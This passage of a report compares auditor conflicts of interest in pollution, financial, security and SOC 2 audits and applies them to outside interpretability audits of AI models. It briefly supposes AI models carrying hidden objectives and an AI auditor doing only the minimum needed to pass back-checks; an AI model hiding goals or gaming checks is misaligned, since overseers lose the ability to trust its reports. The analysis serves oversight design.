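Other experiments directly tested low-balling and the quasi-rent argument by letting participants bid for audit work over several rounds. In the 16 markets of *A Multiperiod Model and Experimental Evidence of Independence and “Lowballing”*, low first bids were common, although prices seldom matched the model's exact predictions. Auditors misreported only when the extra future profit was larger than the extra cost of misreporting, the comparison DeAngelo's theory relies on.

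Auditors can also bid too low by mistake. When several auditors have to guess what a job will cost, the one with the lowest guess tends to win it and lose money, a problem economists call the winner's curse. *The presence and effect of the winner’s curse* found that auditors in the more realistic of two laboratory markets were slow to learn to avoid it, and that those who underbid then put in less effort, even though in theory a low fee gives an auditor no extra reason to do so. Interpretability auditors have little experience of what an audit costs, so they may be prone to the same mistake.

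In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) moved the power to hire and fire auditors from a company's managers to its investors. Auditors then violated independence significantly less often, as one would expect from the quasi-rent argument.

Two other findings don't fit this pattern as easily. Schatzberg, Sevcik and colleagues (2005), in *A reexamination of behavior in experimental audit markets*, found that people with higher scores for moral reasoning were more likely to misreport, though the difference shrank as penalties rose. *Auditor Hiring Control* (2023) found that highly experienced auditors saw a company's management as more powerful when it controlled their hiring, but auditors who saw management as more powerful were also more willing to challenge it. Neither result overturns the others, but both suggest that people don't all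 respond to a conflict of interest in the same way.

### Factory inspections

Records of real inspections give a rough check on the laboratory results. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 inspections that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The inspectors worked on behalf of the brands that bought from the factories, and looked for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits.

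Short and colleagues compared different inspections of each factory and found that inspectors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, about 5.9 instead of 6.5. They also reported 4% fewer if someone on the team had been to the factory before, after allowing for factories' tendency to improve between inspections. Each extra course that the best-trained inspector had taken was associated with about 0.14 more reported violations, so four courses made roughly as much difference as a change of payer.

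Nobody back-checked these inspections, so a lower count could mean a laxer inspector or a better factory. The brands usually decided who would pay, and a brand that passes the bill to its supplier may also care less about what the inspectors find. Short and colleagues found no sign in their interviews that a factory's record influenced who paid, but they could not rule out other hidden differences.

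The effect is also far smaller than the one in Gujarat. That makes sense if choosing the inspector matters more than paying the inspector, because the factories in this study seldom chose their inspectors even when they paid them.

### How far the results apply to interpretability

Duflo and colleagues believe the conflict of interest they found in Gujarat exists in every market for outside audits, though they caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. Interpretability audits differ from pollution audits in ways that affect each part of the reform.

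In the back-checks, a second team could put the same instrument in the same pipe, and a legal limit defined which readings were violations. Interpretability auditors have no such instrument for detecting a hidden objective. If one auditor thinks a component of the shopping assistant represents laptop prices and another thinks it promotes Brand A, they can run more experiments, but no single measurement will show who is right.

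A back-check would be easier on a model in one respect, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of it, whereas emissions vary from day to day and two honest teams can get different results. A second auditor with that copy and the original code could repeat the first auditor's calculations almost perfectly. This would expose an auditor that made up its numbers, as many in Gujarat seem to have done, but not one that chose to examine a part of the model unlikely to reveal problems, or that stopped as soon as the results looked reassuring.

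The accuracy bonus transfers worst to AI audits. Suppose that 10 models out of 100 have a hidden objective, and that a back-checker finds 5 of them and raises no false alarms. An auditor that does no work and declares all 100 sound will disagree with the back-checker about 5 models. An auditor that also finds half the flaws, independently of the back-checker, will disagree about an average of 5 models, because each will find 2.5 that the other missed. Both auditors would therefore earn the same bonus. Under these assumptions, paying for agreement rewards effort only if the back-checker finds more than half of all the flaws.

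Random assignment needs a pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more wanted to take part than the researchers could use. A state certificate was enough to show that a firm could take a water sample. Far fewer teams can search a frontier model for a hidden objective, and no certificate identifies them. With so few auditors to draw from, each can expect to deal with the same developer again soon, perhaps as a customer or an employer. The back-checkers would probably come from the same small group, whereas the engineering colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat never competed with the auditors.

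Start-up costs are another obstacle to random assignment. Where they are high, as in financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year. Longer assignments would spread the cost, but they would also give the auditor and the developer more time to become friendly.

Finally, Gujarat's reform had legal force. Plants had to accept the auditor they were given, and the regulator had ordered utilities cut off at about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. Even so, only the plants that faced the harshest penalties became much cleaner. The White House accord has no legal force, so even a completely honest report might not change what a developer does.

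## What the records of financial auditing show

Listed companies publish their accounts with an auditor's report, so accounting researchers can study the auditor's conflict of interest in a real market. They have data on fees, changes of auditor and later corrections to the accounts for thousands of companies. In the United States, they also have findings from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work.

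### How a listed company hires and pays its auditor

An American company's auditor answers to its audit committee, a group of directors who are not part of management. According to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026*, this committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay, decides whether to keep it and approves any other work it does for the company. The company still pays the auditor, and the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires the company to provide whatever funding the committee thinks appropriate. Congress gave audit committees these powers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron's collapse, so that the managers who prepare the accounts would no longer choose the auditor.

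Mayhew and Pike's experiment moved the choice of auditor from managers to investors. Directors are a weaker substitute for managers than investors are, because they sit on the board of the company under audit and get most of their information from its managers. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 30 auditors for a 2010 paper, many of whom thought managers still strongly influenced the hiring and dismissal of auditors. The White House accord also relies on a board committee, so it may have the same weakness.

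### Why these records are hard to interpret

Researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to plants at random, but listed companies and their auditors choose each other. If clients of large audit firms have fewer errors in their accounts, the firms may do better work, but they may also turn away risky clients, and companies with clean books may prefer a famous auditor. Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011) compared clients of the four largest firms (the "Big Four": Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) with similar clients of smaller firms, and most of the apparent difference in quality disappeared. However, researchers can match companies only on things they can measure, so they can't account for traits such as a finance director's honesty.

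Researchers also seldom learn whether a set of accounts was true, so they use substitutes. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates and that a statistical model can't explain from the company's sales and assets. Large ones suggest managers have manipulated the profit. A going-concern opinion is an auditor's warning of substantial doubt that the company will survive the next year. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published.

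### Low first fees

Simon and Francis (1988) found that American companies paid a new auditor about 24% less in its first year than similar companies paid established auditors, and about 15% less in the next two years, which is the pattern we would expect from low-balling.

At least part of the discount may come from the way companies disclose fees. As Barua and colleagues point out, auditors do some of their work during the year, before the accounts are ready. When a company changes auditor, the old firm and the new one usually both do some of this work, but the company has to disclose only the new firm's fee. Suppose a year's audit costs $1 million and the old auditor does $200,000 of the work before it leaves. If the new auditor charges full price for the rest, the company discloses a fee of $800,000, and a researcher would mistake the difference for a 20% discount.

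*Further Evidence From U.S.-Traded Foreign Companies*, a 2026 sequel to *Are Audit Fees Discounted in Initial Year Audit Engagements?*, still found first-year discounts after allowing for the part-year problem in 5,568 annual records from 2007 to 2018. The discounts varied with the regulatory environment and with how much business the client gave the auditor. *Audit fees during initial engagement in Malaysia* found price cutting in 3,003 annual records from 1996 to 2006, even though the fees were public.

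There is less evidence that cheap first audits are worse. The 2026 paper on foreign companies had mixed results on this. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) found that, among American companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998, auditors in their early years with a client had more often failed to give a going-concern warning beforehand. They may have been eager to keep a new client. But a new auditor also knows less about the business, whatever it charges, and a company that has just changed auditors may have done so because it was in trouble. An interpretability auditor would be similarly unfamiliar with a developer's models in its first year, which a ban on low bids wouldn't fix.

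### Fees for other services

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, audit firms could earn more from consulting for a client than from auditing it. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. Companies began disclosing these fees in 2001, and two groups of researchers soon reached opposite conclusions about them.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) examined about 3,000 companies. Those that paid their auditor more for services other than auditing had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulated earnings. Share prices fell slightly when companies disclosed high fees for these services. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied more than a thousand companies in financial distress. They found no significant link between the fees and an auditor's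 willingness to issue a going-concern opinion, and suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the consulting income.

Both could be right, because the two outcomes expose an auditor to different risks. If a company fails soon after its auditor has given it a clean report, people notice and some of them sue. An auditor that accepts a generous estimate of bad debts will probably face no consequences. However, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the accruals test, adjusting for each company's performance, and found no systematic evidence of bias. Fast-growing companies may simply have unusual accruals and also buy a lot of consulting.

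The evidence from restatements is more mixed. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found no link between restatements and fees for designing financial information systems or for internal audit work, two services that Congress had by then banned auditors from selling to audit clients. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor restated less often, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful about the business, while those that bought more unspecified services restated more often.

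The ban makes it hard to settle the question with later American data. Many judgements in an interpretability audit resemble estimates of bad debts more than going-concern opinions, since few people would ever discover that an auditor had given a suspicious component a harmless label. The reassuring results on going-concern opinions are therefore weak evidence about these judgements.

### Switching auditors to get a better report

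Companies that expect a bad report can look for a more lenient auditor, which accountants call opinion shopping. Early studies suggested that it didn't work. Chow and Rice (1982) found that American companies were more likely to change auditors after an unfavourable report, but those that switched were no more likely to get a favourable report afterwards than those that kept their auditor.

Lennox (2000) argued that this comparison is the wrong one, because a company gains from switching auditors if its report is better than the one it would have received by staying. For example, a struggling company might have a 40% chance of an unfavourable report from its present auditor and a 30% chance from a new one. If a hundred such companies switch, about 30 still get unfavourable reports. That rate is far higher than among healthy companies, so switching looks useless, even though it has spared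 about ten companies an unfavourable report.

To measure that gain, Lennox used data on British listed companies to estimate how the chance of an unfavourable report depended on a company's finances, its previous report and whether it had changed auditor. Lennox then used these estimates to predict the report each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditor. Unfavourable reports would have been more common, so the companies' choices appear to have helped them. This method also covers companies that keep a lenient auditor, which a study of switchers alone would miss.

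The result depends on the model's predictions of events that never happened. If managers knew something about their prospects that wasn't in the data, that knowledge could have affected both their choice of auditor and the report. Even so, Lennox's result agrees with the laboratory experiment in which firms preferred auditors with a record of favourable reports.

American companies must announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the previous auditor. The White House accord has no such requirement, so an AI developer could hire two auditors and publicise only the one it preferred.

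### Rotation, assignment and joint audits

Since 1975, Italy has limited how long an audit firm can stay with a listed company, with a maximum of nine years for most of that time. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied the years before and after these forced changes. Outgoing auditors worked as many hours as before but charged about 7% more than normal in their final year. Incoming auditors initially charged about 16% less than normal while working about 17% more hours, then raised their fees. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

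Because the law sets the timing of these changes, struggling companies are a less likely explanation for the pattern than in studies of voluntary switching. Rotation seems to have produced low-balling and a period of weaker audits while the new firm learned the client's business. It could still prevent the gradual slide that Moore and colleagues described at Enron, but an average over ordinary companies might not show that benefit. Since 2016, the European Union has limited audit firms to ten years with a client, or longer if the company puts the audit out to tender or hires two firms. The United States requires only the partners in charge to rotate, every five years.

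South Korea's regulator has also assigned auditors to some companies. Kim and Yi (2009) found smaller discretionary accruals at these companies than at those that chose their own auditor. This fits the results from Gujarat, but the Korean regulator assigned auditors mainly to companies it already had reason to worry about, and managers may behave better when they know a regulator is watching. A later reform extended assignment to most large listed companies, which get an assigned auditor for three years after choosing their own for six.

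In a joint audit, two firms sign one report. France requires this for listed companies, and Denmark did until 2005. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) used the Danish change to compare joint and single audits, and found that joint audits cost more without any detectable gain in quality. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) suggested a theoretical reason, which is that each firm can leave the hard work to the other, especially when one is much smaller. A back-check avoids this problem because the second team works separately and the first has to answer for any differences.

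### How the PCAOB inspects audits

Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors, not the firm, choose which finished audits to review. They select most because the accounts seem likely to contain a serious error, and a few at random. They then read the auditor's working papers on the riskiest parts of each audit and interview the people who did the work. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and send it a written comment, and the firm can reply before the PCAOB decides whether to publish the finding, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*.

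The choice of which audits to inspect has to stay secret until the inspection starts. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors were going to examine, and staff revised the working papers for some of them after KPMG had already issued its reports. The lists came from people who had left the PCAOB for KPMG and from a PCAOB employee who hoped to do the same. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training exams. People who back-check AI audits could also hope to be hired by the auditors they check.

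A published report sorts its findings by type. Part I.A lists the audits in which the firm signed its opinion without having gathered enough suitable evidence to support it. The opinion may concern the company's accounts or its internal controls, which are the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. Part I.B lists other breaches of auditing rules, and Part I.C lists breaches of independence rules. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's own quality control, and by law it stays secret unless the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months.

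The reports published in August 2026 cover 2025 inspections, mostly of accounts for 2024. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
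| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all firms, the PCAOB found Part I.A deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Smaller firms tend to have higher rates than larger ones.

### Why a deficiency rate is not a rate of false accounts

A Part I.A finding is evidence about how well the auditor checked the accounts, but only weak evidence that the accounts were wrong. For example, an auditor who never visits a warehouse may still approve a correct figure for the stock inside it. Inspectors would record a deficiency because the auditor had no good reason to believe the figure.

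The rate also comes from a sample weighted towards risky audits. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), inspectors in 2024 chose 48 of EY's audits for their risk and 16 in other ways, 12 of them at random. They found deficiencies in 17 of the 48 (35%) and one of the 16 (6%). EY's overall rate of 28% would probably have been much lower if inspectors had picked every audit at random.

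Few findings lead companies to correct their accounts. Inspections of those 18 deficient EY audits led to a restatement at one company and to revised reports on internal controls at that company and one other. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents audit firms, counted one restatement among 312 audits at the six largest firms in the 2025 inspections.

The other 311 sets of accounts may still have been wrong. Inspectors see only the papers the auditor kept and what the company has published, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. If an auditor missed a fraud because it never asked the right question, its papers may contain no trace of the fraud. Someone checking an interpretability audit from the auditor's notes alone would face the same limit, but someone with access to the model could look directly for flaws the auditor missed.

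### Why the rate fell in 2025

EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year. The firm told Ho and Flook that this was a direct result of spending $1 billion on technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) expresses doubt that better auditing explains the whole drop. If the recent trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%, and random variation would produce a fall as large as EY's only about once in 6,000 times.

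The PCAOB warns against comparing years because its inspectors look at a different mix of audits each time. At EY, though, they chose 48 audits for risk, 12 at random and 4 for special topics in both 2024 and 2025. A shift towards random selection therefore can't explain the fall, although inspectors may have picked easier audits within each group. Abroad, by contrast, the share of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022, according to a 2025 survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions reported in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. This is only weak evidence against EY's explanation, because the big firms' foreign affiliates may not have made the same investments.

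The inspectors may have become more lenient, or their superiors may have removed some findings. A firm can ask the PCAOB's governing board to change a draft report, and can then ask the SEC to review the final one before publication. The blog post suggests, based on the reports' dates, that some firms challenged their findings, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. The Big Four's reports all carried the same date a year earlier, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were ready on 21 May, PwC's on 12 June and EY's on 22 July. Challenges do sometimes succeed. In 2026 the PCAOB updated another inspection report because of an SEC determination.

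The law keeps drafts and challenges secret, so outsiders can't tell whether audits or inspections changed more. Like an auditor, a regulator that publishes its inspectors' findings has to persuade readers that it reports what the inspectors found.

### Whether inspection improves audits

Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors were in countries that refused inspections. Companies with auditors open to inspection received more going-concern opinions and more reports of serious weaknesses in internal controls, and they showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. These differences were absent before inspections began. Governments decided which auditors the PCAOB could inspect, so auditors and their clients could not easily choose their group. But the countries that refused, such as China, which did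 not give the PCAOB access until 2022, differed from the others in many ways, and something else could have changed there at the same time.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found that inspected foreign auditors also did better work for clients that weren't listed in the United States, which suggests that the auditors had changed their general methods. DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that US auditors with more deficiencies in their internal-control audits were later more willing to report weak controls at clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors.

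Auditors can also learn from inspections how little work they need to do to pass. Using confidential PCAOB data, Aobdia (2018) found that auditors put more effort into an audit after inspectors had criticised it, but tended to put in less after it had passed. Some seem to have aimed to do just enough to avoid a Part I.A finding. An AI auditor that knew exactly which tests a back-checker would repeat could likewise do only enough work to pass them.

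### The PCAOB's powers and position in late 2026

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that Congress created through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The SEC appoints its board members and approves its budget and rules.

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced most of the board. According to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor who held several leadership roles there. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) put the PCAOB's 2026 budget at $362.1 million. *PCAOB approves five-year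 strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has since approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement.

Enforcement slowed sharply after the regulator's previous chair left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counted 28 completed cases against auditors that year before the departure and five after it. The earlier cases accounted for more than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties. In November 2026, the PCAOB reorganised its enforcement staff into five units, one of which deals with "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

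The board has also loosened some of its rules. In June 2026 it proposed to drop a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it voted to ease the quality-control standard (Cohn, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*, 2026). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) describes a plan to close the office that represented investors.

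Inspections may change more. Logothetis wants them to draw on firms' own assessments of where the risks lie, and said this could mean inspecting more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). In the PCAOB staff's discussion slides, a large firm with lower risks would face 10 to 25 ordinary inspections a year plus some targeted ones, compared with 64 for each Big Four firm in 2025. A severity scale whose worst category is "audit failure" would also replace Part I.A. The PCAOB's August 2026 release makes clear that the board hasn't adopted any of this. If it does, comparisons with earlier deficiency rates will become even harder.

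### What the auditor's report tells its readers

For decades, an auditor's report on a listed company was a page of standard wording, nearly the same for every company. It stated that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position. Standard wording makes problems easy to spot because any change stands out. But an investor can't tell from it whether the auditor had an easy time or nearly refused to sign.

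Since 2019, American auditors have had to describe critical audit matters in their reports. These are issues the auditor discussed with the audit committee that relate to important figures in the accounts and required especially difficult judgement. In a typical case, the auditor might explain that the value of a recently acquired business depends on uncertain sales forecasts, and describe how it tested those forecasts.

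Investors seem to have learned little from critical audit matters. Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023) found no clear sign that share prices responded to them, although companies did revise their own notes on the subjects that auditors raised. Britain introduced a similar requirement in 2013, and Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) found no significant effect there on investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023) studied the British reports and suggest that investors did not react because they already knew about most of the risks from the companies' earlier announcements and accounts.

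Readers of an interpretability audit start with much less information than readers of a financial audit, so they could learn more from a longer report. The report would need to include information the developer hasn't already published, such as which tests the auditor wanted to run but couldn't.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in Asian bank accounts managed by a trustee. EY had audited the company for about a decade and approved its financial statements for every year through 2018. In June 2020, EY refused to sign the 2019 statements. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably didn't exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

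An auditor normally checks a bank balance by writing to the bank. The *Financial Times* reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY, Wirecard's auditor, failed to get confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the company's money, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard itself. The evidence meant to test Wirecard's claims therefore came from Wirecard or someone working with it.

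KPMG was the first auditor to expose the gap. After newspaper reports of fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019 to investigate specific allegations, including claims that the company's business with outside partners in Asia wasn't real. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it couldn't confirm that the revenue from this business existed, because it hadn't received the records it needed. Wirecard chose and paid KPMG too, but KPMG was answering a narrower question during a public scandal and hadn't signed any of the earlier accounts.

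EY may have trusted forged papers, or found it awkward to demand better ones after accepting similar papers the year before. Either would explain what happened without EY having knowingly protected a client. The German audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, and in 2023 fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

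An interpretability auditor can rely on its client in the same way. If the developer's staff run the auditor's code and send back the activations, the auditor needs an independent way to confirm that the activations came from the model the developer sells.

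## What penetration testing and security certification show

An interpretability auditor's work is closer to a penetration tester's than to an accountant's. A company hires a penetration tester to attack its computer systems, within agreed limits, and report the weaknesses that would let a real attacker in. A retailer might give a tester five days to break into its website, for example. The tester would map the site, look for outdated software and badly protected forms, and might use one of these weaknesses to reach the customer records.

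A penetration test of a website has no natural end, because nobody has a complete list of the site's weaknesses. The client decides which systems the tester may attack and for how long, and usually can't tell a skilled tester from a mediocre one. If the tester finds nothing, the site may be secure, or the tester may have run out of time or ideas. The same is true of a search for a hidden objective in a model. But a tester who gets in can prove it by showing the client its own customer records, whereas an interpretability auditor who finds a suspicious component has much weaker evidence of a hidden objective.

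Penetration testers also have a reason to find problems, since their goal is to break in and doing so impresses their colleagues. Interpretability researchers can likewise build a career on a striking discovery, which may offset some of the pressure to please the developer.

### What buyers and testers told researchers

For *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr (2016) interviewed 54 people about this market, most of them in Britain: 32 from testing firms, 15 clients and 9 from bodies that set standards, two of whom also worked for testing firms.

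The interviewees did not agree on what a penetration test was. Some firms broke into systems, while others found a weakness and only reasoned about whether an attacker could use it. Some sold little more than an automated scan as a penetration test. One client said that "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Testers complained that clients bought mainly on price, and one said clients were "just looking for a tick in the box".

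Clients could also limit what a test would find. British public bodies need a test under a government scheme called CHECK before they can join the network that connects them. Several clients said that other public bodies narrowed the scope of these tests because the scheme punished bad results, and two testers had heard the same. This is hearsay, since nobody admitted to doing it. But AI developers would have the same incentive to leave out the parts of a model that worry them if a regulator penalised them for what an audit found and let them set its scope.

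Some clients changed the test after the tester had proposed a plan. In social engineering tests, for example, testers try to trick employees into giving away passwords or letting a stranger into the building. Testers said they might propose targeting a senior executive, and the client would send back a list of more junior staff.

Testing firms had no common method. Half of the 32 testers mentioned guidance from OWASP, which publishes web security advice. Most firms mixed several sources, and one tester reported using "whatever's available". Testers opposed a compulsory method because systems differ and change quickly. They were much keener on common definitions, which 18 testers and 5 clients supported, although the researchers did not ask everyone.

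Reports also varied, with clients' opinions ranging from "very impressed" to "atrocious". Testers were satisfied with their own reports but scathing about their competitors'. Small clients were the happiest, and large ones with their own technical staff saw the most variation. We would expect this if many buyers can't recognise a poor report, though large clients may simply have seen more reports.

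Only nine testers said their reports included a proof of concept, such as a command that the client could run to reproduce the weakness. Most firms offered to retest instead, usually for an extra fee, and one tester called leaving out the details a "business decision". Firms also scored the severity of weaknesses in different ways, so clients struggled to compare reports. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024) has since set a template to make reports for financial companies more uniform.

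These interviews show what people thought of penetration tests, but nobody attacked the same systems again to count what the testers had missed.

### Six scanners and a website full of holes

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) measured missed flaws directly. Visa, Mastercard and other card brands set up a council that writes security rules for everyone who handles card payments. An online shop must show its bank every quarter that it complies. Most shops do this by filling in a questionnaire about themselves and passing an automatic scan that a scanning company runs over the internet. Only large merchants need an auditor to visit.

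The researchers built a working online shop called BuggyCart with 35 deliberate security flaws. Six concerned how the shop stored data, which no outside scan could detect. Of the other 29, the council's rules required merchants to fix 26 before a scanner could certify the site. The researchers then bought or took free trials of six scanning services, four of which the council had approved. They submitted the site with every flaw in place, fixed only what each service required, and resubmitted it until it passed.

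All six scanners certified the site while it still had serious flaws. The researchers kept the companies anonymous, and scanners C and D used the same scanning system.

| Scanner | Price | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Found, but no fix required | Left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| B | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 3 | 15 |
| C and D | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 7 | 18 |
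| E | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 7 | 20 |
| F | $67 a month | No | 7 | 4 | 25 |

Most of the remaining flaws were ones the scanners had missed. None of the six detected the SQL injection flaws in two login forms, which let an attacker send commands straight to the shop's database. The site's logs show that each scanner sent between 24,000 and 147,000 requests, many of them testing for this kind of flaw. Of four general-purpose website scanners, one detected the flaw in one of the forms and the other three detected neither. So weak tools seem to have been the main problem here.

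The flaws that scanners found and let pass are harder to excuse. All six found that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database. Under the council's scanning guidelines, a site should fail for this, but only A and B failed it, and the other four listed it as a minor issue. The paper's detailed count has five of the six scanners breaking the guidelines, though its abstract gives six.

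Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanner may make more money, because shops that keep failing can switch to another scanner. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, because the shop chose the scanner in every case and there were no bank-chosen scanners for comparison. A higher price did not always mean better quality, since the $250 scanner left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one, but six scanners are too few to establish a pattern.

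To win approval, a scanning company has to find flaws on the council's own test sites, and it must requalify every year. The approved scanners had passed this test and still missed at least eight of BuggyCart's 29 flaws, possibly because the companies learn what the test sites contain. The council told the researchers that it keeps changing the sites to prevent this. It also warns or removes scanners after feedback from their customers, but a shop has little reason to complain that its scan was too easy to pass.

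The researchers then checked 1,203 real websites that took card payments. To avoid disrupting them, they tested for only 17 of the 29 flaws and sent very few requests. Of these sites, 94% had at least one flaw, and 86% had at least one that the rules required the owner to fix. Customers' details could travel unencrypted on 14% of the sites, a flaw that all six scanners had missed on BuggyCart.

The 86% figure depends heavily on one test. About 63% of the sites loaded code from other companies' servers without checking that nobody had tampered with it, and no other flaw that had to be fixed was nearly as common. The researchers also assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, since banks require one, but they couldn't confirm this for each site. Some owners may have introduced a flaw after their last scan, and some banks may not have checked the paperwork.

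### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

A weak certificate can be worse than uninformative if the companies that most want it are the ones with something to hide. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results*, found this pattern among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of such seals. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, SiteAdvisor, a service that rated website safety, classed 5.4% of those with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type.

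Economists call this adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, whereas a dubious one gains a lot. Suppose 300 of 10,000 websites are untrustworthy, and 10% of these apply for a seal, compared with 4% of the honest ones. The certifier receives 30 untrustworthy applicants and 388 honest ones. If it approves everyone, 7.2% of the sites with a seal are untrustworthy, more than twice the 3% among all sites. Even if it never rejects an honest site, it has to reject 60% of the untrustworthy applicants for sites with the seal to be as trustworthy as the average site.

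TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. A rejection rate is useful only with some idea of who applied. In the example, a certifier that rejected 12% of applicants without distinguishing good from bad would leave the share of untrustworthy sites at 7.2%.

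The comparison has weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. TRUSTe certified how sites handled personal information, while SiteAdvisor considered other dangers, such as harmful downloads. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* criticised TRUSTe for certifying too many sites that distributed intrusive downloads, and reported that TRUSTe did not handle cases involving software. Some of the sites that Edelman counted against TRUSTe may therefore have met its standards, although the seal would still have misled visitors who took it to mean that a site was safe.

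BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better in Edelman's comparison, so adverse selection doesn't make every certificate worthless. Adverse selection is also a smaller problem when everyone has to take part. All six signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire an outside auditor, so having one reveals little about a developer. But a developer with something to hide can still look for a weaker auditor or a narrower scope.

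### SOC 2 reports

Companies that handle other businesses' data often have to show their customers a SOC 2 ("system and organization controls") report. In the report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security measures, such as who can access customer data and how quickly the company removes departing employees' accounts. Only certified public accountants may carry out the examination. As the Journal of Accountancy explains, the report is not a certification, although many companies advertise themselves as "SOC 2 compliant". The company under examination hires and pays the accountant, and often wants the report quickly because a large sale depends on it.

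Software companies now sell platforms that speed this up. A typical platform supplies ready-made security policies, collects evidence from the client's systems and refers the client to an accounting firm. The evidence gathering can save time, but the referrals undermine DeAngelo's argument that an auditor's other clients help to keep it honest. Suppose one platform sends an accounting firm 90 of its 100 clients and promises all of them a smooth audit. The firm could then lose all 90 if it fails one of them, so its other clients give it a reason not to report problems.

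The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* (2026) warned accountants that accepting an unrealistic deadline, or a referral from a platform that promises favourable results, could call their independence into question.

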